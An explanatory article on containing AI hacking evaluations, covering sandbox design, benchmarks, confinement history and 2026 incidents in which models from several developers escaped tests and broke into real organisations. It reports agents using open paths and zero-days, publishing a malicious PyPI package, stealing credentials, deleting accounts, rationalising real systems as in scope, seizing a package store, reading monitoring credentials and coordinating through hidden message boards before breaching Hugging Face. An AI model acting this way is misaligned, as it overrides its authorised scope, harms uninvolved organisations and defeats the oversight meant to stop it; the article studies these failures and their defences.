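# Containment in AI Testing: Can Defences Keep Pace with Model Capabilities?

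## What is a contained test, and why are safeguards switched off in it?

In AI testing, containment means keeping a test's effects inside the test. It consists of isolation, which blocks access to other systems, along with monitoring and the means to stop a run. Containment is needed because of how developers test frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Before releasing one, a developer usually runs capability evaluations, which test the most the model can do. To measure hacking ability, developers have the model attack mock-up targets with real tools, and the same attacks would work on similar systems outside the test. In 2026, several of these tests reached the computers of real organisations.

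### One test from start to finish

Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists also use for training. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the usual setup in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The model is given a fictional scenario and told that a secret piece of text, the flag, is on another machine on the network. It has to break in and retrieve the flag without being told how. The flag is stronger evidence of a break-in than the model's own report, because a model can report a break-in that didn't happen but can hardly guess the flag.

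*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks of this kind, built from real flaws in 53 widely used open-source projects. Each task imitates the period after a security update, when the repaired program is public but many users still run the old one. The agent receives both versions in compiled form, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. It gets no description of the flaw and has to work out what the update repaired, then use the flaw to attack a copy of the old program on a victim machine.

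An agent is an AI model given tools, such as a command line, and left to pursue a task over many steps. The model writes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the output, and the model reads that and writes the next command. Wijayadi and colleagues set a nominal budget of 1,000 calls to the model for each attempt.

The agent does all this in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit which files, programs and networks it can reach. The CyberBinGym sandbox is divided into compartments. The agent works in two of them, one with modern analysis software and the other with the older system libraries that the target program needs to run. The victim program runs in its own compartment under an account with few rights, while the flag belongs to the machine's administrator. Another compartment controls traffic to the outside.

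At the end, the agent submits two things, which the testers score separately. The first is an input that makes the old version fail in the expected way and leaves the repaired version unharmed. Software checks this on hidden copies of both. The second is the flag. A correct flag does not earn credit by itself because, as Wijayadi and colleagues point out, an agent can also use the skills it needs for the target against the test environment. An agent that took the flag from the environment would have skipped the exercise. The researchers therefore read the records of the runs by hand and rejected flags obtained by a shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the strongest of the three models they tested, found the flaw in 88% of the tasks and earned credit for the flag in 20%. The corresponding figures were 85% and 6% for Claude Opus 5, and 64% and 0% for Kimi K3.

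*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design on a larger scale, with 898 tasks and a two-hour limit for each in its main comparison. The agent starts with an input that already triggers the flaw and has to develop it into a working attack. A second AI agent then reads the record to judge whether the first used the intended flaw. In the tasks aimed at the core of the Linux operating system, the agent starts inside a practice sandbox on the target machine and has to escape it to reach the flag. These tasks therefore measure the ability to escape a sandbox, while the security of the real sandbox around the whole test depends on the model lacking that ability.

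The test's scope, meaning the systems and actions it authorises, includes the practice sandbox but not the real one. An agent may have trouble telling what is in scope. Test designers deliberately put realistic details into their fictional networks, and Anthropic notes that a realistic-looking target would therefore not be a clear sign to a model that it had left the simulation.

### What isolates the agent

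The compartments in CyberBinGym are containers. Programs in a container have their own files and their own view of the network, but they share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer. Containers start quickly and use few computing resources, which suits a test with hundreds of runs. However, a serious flaw in the shared kernel can weaken every container on the machine.

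A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own kernel. A program that takes control of the virtual machine must still get past the software that runs it to escape. Testers can also run containers inside a virtual machine. Wang and colleagues run their targets in containers when the exercise concerns ordinary programs or part of a web browser, and start a new virtual machine for each connection when the target is the kernel. A container alone would be a poor choice for kernel targets, because the agent would be trying to break the same kernel that keeps it contained.

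The controls on outgoing connections, not the kind of compartment, determine what the agent can reach over the network. In CyberBinGym only one component, a proxy, has a link to the outside; all other traffic stays on an internal network. The proxy passes web traffic to a short list of destinations: the companies' servers that run the models, the public store of Python software packages, and the official package stores of two versions of Linux. The researchers also switched off web search. They say the aim is to limit access to outside information about the flaws, so that the agent cannot look up the answer. The list also protects outsiders, though not completely, because each permitted destination is a live service that somebody else runs.

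A stricter design would allow no connections. This is hard to do because the agent needs its model, which usually runs elsewhere, and often needs software that the testers did not think to install. Large developers provide such software through shared services. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the environment OpenAI used until July 2026. Each run had its own container, which was supposed to get software packages from an internal store of copies of public packages. Some workloads could also read web pages through a central cache that applied OpenAI's rules on permitted destinations. These rules were stricter for some workloads than for others.

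An agent in such a sandbox has no direct connection to the internet, but it can talk to a service that has one. If that service has a flaw, the agent may be able to exploit it to reach the internet. OpenAI concludes in the same report that blocking direct access was not enough where workloads could reach and exploit shared services. So even when a sandbox is described as "not connected to the internet", it matters a great deal what the machines it can reach are connected to.

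The rest of containment consists of monitoring a run and being able to stop it. The hand-checked records in CyberBinGym are used for scoring and later re-examination. Testers can withdraw a score after such an audit, but by then it is too late to recall a message that has reached someone else's computer. To prevent that, testers need a person or program that watches the agent as it works and can end the run.

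### Why developers remove the safeguards

Safeguards are the protections a developer adds to a released model. The best known are classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Developers also monitor use of their products for signs of abuse. OpenAI says its coding product also has standing instructions for the model to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews certain actions before they run.

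A hacking test with working classifiers would mostly measure the classifiers. They would block the task, the model would score low, and the developer would learn little about what the model could do for someone who got around them. The developer also needs the score without safeguards to decide how strong the released product's safeguards must be, a reason both Anthropic and OpenAI give. Academic testers also switch safeguards off, under special agreements. CyberBinGym and ExploitGym ran their main experiments this way to find what they call the "capability boundary".

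Testing the product with everything switched on is also worthwhile, but it answers a different question, about what an ordinary customer can obtain.

A deeper reason to remove anything that might hold a model back is that tests can underestimate its ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can establish only a lower bound. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean either that it cannot or that the testers asked badly, gave it poor tools or stopped too soon. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type in a set of tests. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Classifiers would further lower a figure that may already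 be too low. In its ExploitGym runs, OpenAI instead gave some agents far more room for reasoning than its customers can buy.

Switching off safeguards usually leaves a model's safety training in place. Developers train models to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful actions, and because this training changes the model itself, it remains when the classifiers are removed. A "helpful-only" model is a version without this training. Anthropic sometimes tests such versions, because a refusal counts as a failure and can hide an ability, but it states that the models in its 2026 incidents had their safety training and lacked only the classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI counts model training, as well as classifiers, among its production safeguards, and writes that research workloads often run without these safeguards. "Safeguards off" can therefore describe models that differ in how cautious they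 are, so comparing two tests requires knowing which protections the developer removed.

Switching off safeguards for the measurement makes the test less safe. Both companies judge that protections on their released products would have flagged or blocked what their models did in the 2026 incidents. These are the companies' own assessments, made afterwards, but they are plausible, because the developer removes a layer of protection just when it asks the model to attack something. Anthropic says this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

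However, measuring a model's maximum ability does not require testers to switch off all monitoring. A classifier that blocks an answer changes the score, but an alarm that reports an unexpected outside connection does not, unless someone stops the run, and by then the test has already gone wrong. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs among the measures that would have helped reveal its problem sooner.

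### Containing actions and guarding weights

A developer also has to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers. People often discuss weight security together with containment, but it is mainly about keeping thieves out, whereas containment limits what an agent inside a test can do to systems outside.

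In CyberBinGym, containing the agent's actions and protecting the model's weights are separate problems. The model runs on its developer's servers, and only its commands take effect in the sandbox's containers. Even a perfect sandbox would not stop someone from stealing the weights from those servers, and securing the weights would not stop the agent from attacking a website outside the test.

The two overlap in a few places. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers may have an advantage over attackers because they can use models without safety training, or train a model further for dangerous tasks. The advantage lasts only as long as nobody steals the weights. They also consider the possibility that a model could get past its developer's internal security and send out its own weights. Anthropic reports that no model in its incidents tried to do this, and that it runs these evaluations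 on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

### Earlier ideas about confinement

The problem of running untrusted programs is much older than modern AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs another person's program on confidential data. The program may do its job properly and still pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson asked how to confine an arbitrary program so that it could not leak anything.

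His simplest answer was total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." He showed that this would suffice but called it impractical, because even an ordinary request to the operating system can carry a signal. He also described covert channels, effects that nobody intended as communication, such as the load a program puts on the computer. Instead of total isolation, he proposed a rule he called transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. In a present-day sandbox, this means the testers need good grounds for trusting the package store, or they have to confine it as tightly as the agent.

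Lampson assumed that designers already knew how to prevent unauthorised access well enough, which is a less safe assumption now. He focused on the leaks that remained when access controls worked, and he worried about programs leaking a customer's secrets. The agent in a hacking test usually has no secrets worth leaking. The danger is what it might do to other people's machines, and its task is to practise the unauthorised access that Lampson took to be under control.

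Four decades later, writers on future AI took up confinement again, often calling it "boxing". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They had in mind a superintelligence, far more capable than people and possibly with flawed goals, and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol that might delay harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from it. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped only to gain researchers some time.

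Both proposals dealt with a system that would be dangerous even if it could only talk, so they restricted its communication with the people overseeing it. In a set of slides, the computer scientist James Babcock credits Yampolskiy with the strictest version, which limits the system to answering a small number of multiple-choice questions. A few bits of output leave no room for hidden messages or tricks, but they also rule out a hacking test, which has to give the agent a command line, tools and a machine to attack. Present models do not fit the old assumption about ability either, as the 20% success rate in CyberBinGym shows. A model can fail at most exploitation tasks and still do damage if the target is weak enough.

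Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) came closer to present practice. They proposed guidelines for sandbox software that would contain programs of any level of intelligence, and they listed cyberattacks from inside the container as a threat, along with leaks and the manipulation of people.

### Open paths and breakouts

An agent can leave a sandbox through an open path, which is a connection to the outside that a configuration mistake left available. In a breakout, the agent instead defeats a control that was in place, for instance by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker when it is first exploited. Anthropic uses this distinction to separate its own incidents, in which Claude models reached the internet through an open path, from OpenAI's. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it makes its models look better, but OpenAI's own report confirms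 that its agents circumvented network controls by exploiting the package store.

When an agent leaves through an open path, testers learn that the set-up had a mistake but very little about the model, since a weak agent could use the same path. They can find open paths by checking every connection before the run. A breakout shows that a model could defeat a particular control, and a stronger model may defeat more. To prevent breakouts, testers need controls that withstand attack, including through flaws that nobody has yet discovered.

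Both terms describe only how the agent got out of the sandbox, not what it believed about its surroundings or what it did next. Anthropic's models left by an open path, but they then had to defeat the defences of the real companies they broke into.

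## How can one setting be all that separates a test from a real attack?

In most software tests, a forgotten internet connection does little harm. In a hacking test it may be the only thing that has to go wrong. The reasoning is short:

1. The model is able to break into real systems, or at least into poorly defended ones.
2. Its task is to break into something.
3. The testers have switched off the safeguards that would block an attack by the released product.
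4. Isolation is therefore the only barrier left between the agent and other people's computers.
5. If isolation depends on one setting, so does the safety of everyone outside the test.

One wrong setting would not be enough to turn a test into a real attack if testers kept other barriers, such as a monitor that ends the run when the agent makes an unexpected connection. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's own tests had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration of the test environment.

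### How Anthropic found the open path

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic published the findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

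All six runs took place in test environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company that works for several AI developers. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says that neither company knew of the fault before the review. Unlike in the Hugging Face breach, no agent had to get past a security control to leave the test environment.

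The misunderstanding left a connection open and also made the prompt false, which gave the models a reason to treat real computers as part of the test. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that disables several protections at once. A model's restraint, its tendency to stay within scope when it could leave, matters most when isolation has failed, but here the same mistake removed the isolation and probably weakened the restraint. The prompt also set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag, so the agent had no rule to fall back on when the claim about the internet proved wrong.

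In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that its search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Anthropic reported it in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, bringing the total to seven runs in four incidents and correcting the July statement that the earliest cases dated from April.

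Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic has not published how many of the 141,006 runs had an open path, so dividing the incident count by that total would not show how often an agent with an open path uses it.

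### What the agents did outside

In each of the seven runs, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic's July report stresses that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not need complex flaws.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same real company. The agent's task was to find the name of someone who used a fictional firm's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without finding the name. It then searched more widely and came across a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional firm's. The July report described stolen credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of customer data, and called this the most serious impact of the three incidents. The September assessment adds that the agent altered user records,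 deleted an account and copied users' chat histories.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, and said so in 89% of its answers when Anthropic replayed the run and paused it at various points to ask. In 75% it also said that it was authorised to access the system. It reasoned in writing that the organisers must have included the company, because the company shared the target's name and the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that it had none. It did not stop on its own in any of the four runs. In the run that Anthropic examined, the attack ended when the company's system stopped responding.

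In the incident that worries Anthropic most, which took place in a single run, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. To open a PyPI account, it first looked for a phone number, and tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Anthropic now believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One system leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter the system owner's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when its time ran out.

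Early in that run, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The July report largely accepted that the model believed this. For the September assessment, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the run, one piece at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

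Another experiment makes it even harder to blame the model's actions on a false belief. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of replays.

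An unnamed research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, left its exercise because the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The agent went looking for the target, reached the internet, and ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, assumed some of the machines it found were other contestants' targets, and broke into one company's system, where it downloaded files and left a script for controlling the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope, and stopped.

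In July, Anthropic presented that decision as a hopeful sign because the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped. The September replays were much less encouraging. They started at the moment of recognition and ran for up to ten actions, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of them. It might still have stopped later, as Anthropic says, but it repeated the decision too rarely to be relied on.

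In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The agent determined that the exercise had become impossible and tried to abort, but the abort command failed because of a separate misconfiguration in Anthropic's testing software. The agent then found an open path, gained administrator rights on an outsider's machine, collected more credentials, changed the machine's settings to make access easier and read one person's private information. It tried to give up seven more times before it reached its compute limit. When Anthropic later asked what the machines were, the model always answered that they belonged to the exercise or had been included by arrangement.

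Anthropic revised its verdict as well as its account of the facts. In July it had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was mainly at fault. In September it identified two faults in the models as well: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also conceded that it should not have relied on the models' own statements to describe what they believed. It still holds that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

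The facts about the intrusions are more certain than the explanations for them. Anthropic's replays start from edited records, other AI models graded most of the results, and the company has examined the January case only briefly. Anthropic is also assessing its own product, though it has signed an agreement giving METR access to the records and to employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

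### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) describes an exercise much like the one given to Opus 4.7. The instructions ruled out internet access, but the environment had it by mistake, and the fictional target's name matched a real web address. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real site, then found and used credentials for operating it. When OpenAI published its account on 4 August, Irregular had found no harm beyond the site's own data. Neither developer names the organisation, so both companies' models may have attacked the same one. Anthropic did find signs in its records that someone else had been there, and it suspects other AI agents left them.

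Meta's case became public the same week. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of the company's models internet access during a test. The model, Muse Spark, exploited a security flaw at another company. Meta's published description gives little more detail. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran (Willison, 2026). If none of the victims overlap, models from the four developers entered the systems of nine organisations because of this fault.

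Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue, and concludes that they are evidence more about supplier management than about what models can do. This is right about how the agents got out. Because the incidents share a cause, anyone counting incidents to estimate the risk that developers are losing control of their models should count this fault once. The conclusion is less convincing about what the agents did next. The fault gave them a connection, but their own conduct and abilities explain why some of them entered strangers' databases. Opus 4.7 carried on at a company it had identified as real, while the research model stopped.

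An error by a shared supplier can also cause failures at several companies that might seem to be testing independently. ComplexDiscovery lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the clients of Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs. Anthropic says that outside partners supply more varied exercises than it could build alone, as well as an independent assessment. But if two developers run their tests in the same faulty environment, comparing results protects neither of them.

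The arrangement did help once somebody had noticed the problem. One customer's search led the supplier to a fault that affected at least three others, and a single repair fixed it for all of them. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure. He says the "isolation guards" were not set up as intended for these tests, and that the company solved the problem in a day.

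News of it reached the public much more slowly. In early August Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google's case came out six weeks later, although Irregular now says that it had told the developers concerned in late July. A customer in this position depends on the supplier to tell it that its tests went wrong. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that if a supplier discovers a fault months after a test, the customer should be able to find out whether its own runs used the faulty configuration. That requires a lasting record of the set-up behind every run, without which the supplier may be unable to answer even if it wants to.

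### Was it really one setting?

"One setting" may be too simple a description. Bloomberg notes that Lahav has disclosed few technical details, and in Anthropic's accounts, agents reached the internet from different places. One had a direct connection from its own compartment, another found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access, and the research model went through the target machines. The exercises also differed. A single wrong decision about the environment, with effects in several places, could explain all this, but so could several related mistakes.

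The argument holds whether one setting was wrong or several, because it requires only that no independent barrier stood behind the configuration. One wrong setting and five wrong settings are equally dangerous if they all follow from the same misunderstanding and nobody checks the result. A developer could not fix the problem by duplicating the setting, because two firewalls set up by the same person from the same mistaken instructions would both be open.

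The January case also shows that two protections can fail for unrelated reasons. Anthropic had given the agent an abort command, and the agent tried to use it, but a mistake unrelated to Irregular's network had broken it. Both protections were faulty long before anyone needed them, which is easy to overlook with equipment that is rarely used.

### Barriers that the argument leaves out

Other barriers remained beyond isolation. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour. (Anthropic's July report gives roughly an hour, and the September assessment gave 90 minutes before it was corrected.) The registry had also slowed the agent down earlier. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within its first 70 actions but published nothing until about action 1,400, having spent much of the time in between obtaining an account. The research model tried to enter several neighbouring systems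 and got into one. Limits on time and computing ended two of the runs, and one model stopped by itself.

These barriers reduced the damage, but they are poor substitutes for containment. Most of them belonged to outsiders who had never agreed to take part in a test. The package ran on fifteen machines before the registry removed it, and it could have done far more harm in the same hour if ordinary customers had installed it instead of companies that inspect packages for a living. The run limits cut the agent off regardless of what it was doing.

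An open path alone was also not enough to produce an attack. In six of the seven runs, the agent went outside after it had lost its target or failed to find the flag there. Mythos 5 is the doubtful case, since Anthropic isn't sure whether the model's plan was close to the intended solution. An agent that can finish its exercise has less reason to explore, so the argument should include a further condition, that something draws the agent towards the exit. Hacking tests easily meet this condition because their designers reward persistence and looking for unexpected ways in, and a large set of exercises usually includes some that are broken.

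A reliable way to give up might have helped. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where its target vanished, but told the model it could end a task that had become impossible, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. The model gave up within four turns in every replay. It gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays when Anthropic offered the choice later, after the model had begun to debate whether the internet was real. These were replays of one incident, but the result fits the January run, in which the agent asked to stop before it had attacked anyone.

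The argument understates the danger in one respect, because a model doesn't have to be among the latest to attack real systems. The agents in these incidents got in through weak passwords and similar lapses, and the one in January was an unfinished version of a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. With hundreds of millions of machines to choose from, an agent doesn't have to be good at breaking into well-defended ones. Developers therefore needed dependable isolation well before their models could do the harder exercises in the tests.

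### Checks that would have caught the fault

Anthropic's July report lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The testers could have checked every route to the internet before starting, told the models which systems were in scope, watched the records during the runs, and reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic admits that it had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts after the fact. None of these measures requires the safeguards to be on, so hacking tests do not have to rely on a single layer the way these companies' tests did.

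Checking the connections is the simplest of these measures. A tester can start the environment without an agent and see whether anything inside it can reach an outside address. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to confirm that each exercise has a solution. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), counts keeping models off the internet during a test among "basic control measures". Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

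The wording of the prompt matters too. Anthropic now recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of a statement that the model has no access. If the configuration is wrong, the statement is false and misleads the model, but the instruction still applies. An instruction is easy to add, though it works only if the model obeys it. There is some evidence that one would have helped with Opus 4.7. In replays from the point where it had found the real company, the model went on to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

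Live monitoring could have helped even after every earlier check had failed, because these attacks were slow. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its thirtieth action, more than a thousand actions before it published the package. An alarm at the first outside connection would have given a person ample time to end the run. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors, which can stop an action before it takes effect, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But Anthropic built them after it knew what had happened, so this result is weak evidence that they would catch the next failure. One of its existing monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

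## What happened when models broke through isolation that was in place?

Unlike the agents in Irregular's faulty environments, OpenAI's agents had to defeat a control to reach the internet. In July 2026 they exploited a zero-day vulnerability in software that OpenAI had made accessible to them, got onto the internet and spent three days breaking into Hugging Face. Agents had misused the same software since the spring, and OpenAI staff had noticed signs of this on three occasions. The company had repaired the software less than two days before agents got through it again.

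### No internet, but a shared package store

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach the internal package store, which had one. The store ran Artifactory, a commercial product made by JFrog.

The arrangement also had a weakness that did not depend on any unknown flaw. Many research workloads, in both training and testing, shared the same store and login credentials. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could therefore read and write in the same place, so the store linked the sandboxes to one another as well as to the outside.

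### The first messages between agents

According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a stray file to the store on 20 April. On 8 May, in a training run, OpenAI unintentionally set an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents it could not reach. After working on it at length, the agent tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database it didn't have. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. They did not need an exploit, because the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write to the store.

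By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, relying partly on notes from this improvised message board. The same day, agents in an unrelated workload misused OpenAI's shared cache of web pages. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had left exposed online, and used them without permission to create a repository and a small relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July attack, in which agents broke into Hugging Face more than six weeks later.

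Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents on the internet that were not supposed to have access to it. OpenAI describes no response to these sightings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists them among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in a run of ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, exploited another unknown flaw and made themselves administrators of the store. One set up an account to keep that access. Over the following eight days, agents ran commands there and shared the results and any credentials they found with each other.

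A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI, they also found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a stepping stone to other machines. On-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. A likely one is that scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so an alert of this kind can look like the exercise going to plan. But the responders knew that the store was part of the equipment that kept the exercise contained, not a target in any exercise, and that agents were working their way through it. OpenAI would have lost some test results by stopping the run, but letting it continue left agents in control of the store for another week.

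Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on an assessment it made when the test began. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports Alabi's view that each time the agent gains a new ability or tool during a long run, testers should reassess the run and decide whether to continue it. Alabi commented in July, before OpenAI published its timeline, but the decision of 27 June fits his description well.

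### The outage of 4 and 5 July

The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders investigated the crash the next day and found an account, repositories and plug-ins that no employee had authorised. It had taken OpenAI nine days to discover that agents had administrator control. The company took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point and did not see what the agents' messages meant. But another team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June.

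### A repair that lasted 47 hours

OpenAI brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July at 01:16 UTC. It had removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the part of the software with the known flaw, and limited the kinds of request that agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog the same day. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the store failed early that afternoon, so the rebuild had some effect. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached a public website through a different flaw in the same software.

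The 47-hour figure does not measure how long a model needs to find a zero-day. The hacking tests had been running again for about a day at most when the agents got out, which makes the repair look even weaker. But OpenAI was running a very large number of agents, which together could put far more effort into the search than one agent could in the same time. OpenAI said in its first public statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, that the models had "spent a substantial amount of inference compute" on getting out. The model behind most of the activity had also been trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available, and rebuilding the software did not remove whatever it had learned from them.

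The repair would probably have failed soon in any case, because thousands of agents were free to look for other flaws and the arrangement that made any such flaw dangerous was still in place. Willison (2026) points out that the notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight separate flaws and credit OpenAI staff with finding them, though the agents may not have used all eight.

The isolation depended heavily on the package store, as an episode on 9 July shows. An agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then connected through the package store.

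### What happened at Hugging Face

Before attacking Hugging Face, the agents exploited other people's security lapses. On 9 July they broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, had left open to the internet, and then used it as a base. Modal says its own platform was not breached. The agents also used a leaked credential to store files in someone's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board, which agents had set up within a day of getting out.

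In the early hours of 11 July, the agents obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on them. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several clusters, the groups of linked computers that run the company's services. By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off, they had run code on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They had also obtained credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent changed a copy of Hugging Face's private source code and proposed the change to the company, but the change never went into the product. IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets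 or software packages.

The attack was more remarkable for its speed than for its methods. Security researchers who studied Hugging Face's records thought the techniques were old, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. Hugging Face stressed that agents can test many more routes than a person can, and replace a failed one faster. Martin Alderson, whose commentary Willison (2026) discusses, notes that the company also gives attackers more openings than most services do, because running untrusted models and code is part of its business.

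Hugging Face stopped the attack without help from OpenAI, which did not know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected any of its own data.

### The alert of 19 July and the link on 20 July

When OpenAI did receive an alert, on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, it concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, not on Hugging Face. The monitoring tool had flagged unusual use of accounts associated with the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents took control of a machine that the store ran on and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. The monitoring was therefore not independent of the systems it was supposed to watch.

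The same day, in a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to make themselves administrators again. Stopping a run did not reset the environment, because anything agents left in the store was still there for the next run.

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation and had seen the address of OpenAI's package store in its records of the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

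The alert came twelve days after the agents reached the internet, and only because they had also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Otherwise, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the breach from Hugging Face, or much later.

### What the outside reviewers found

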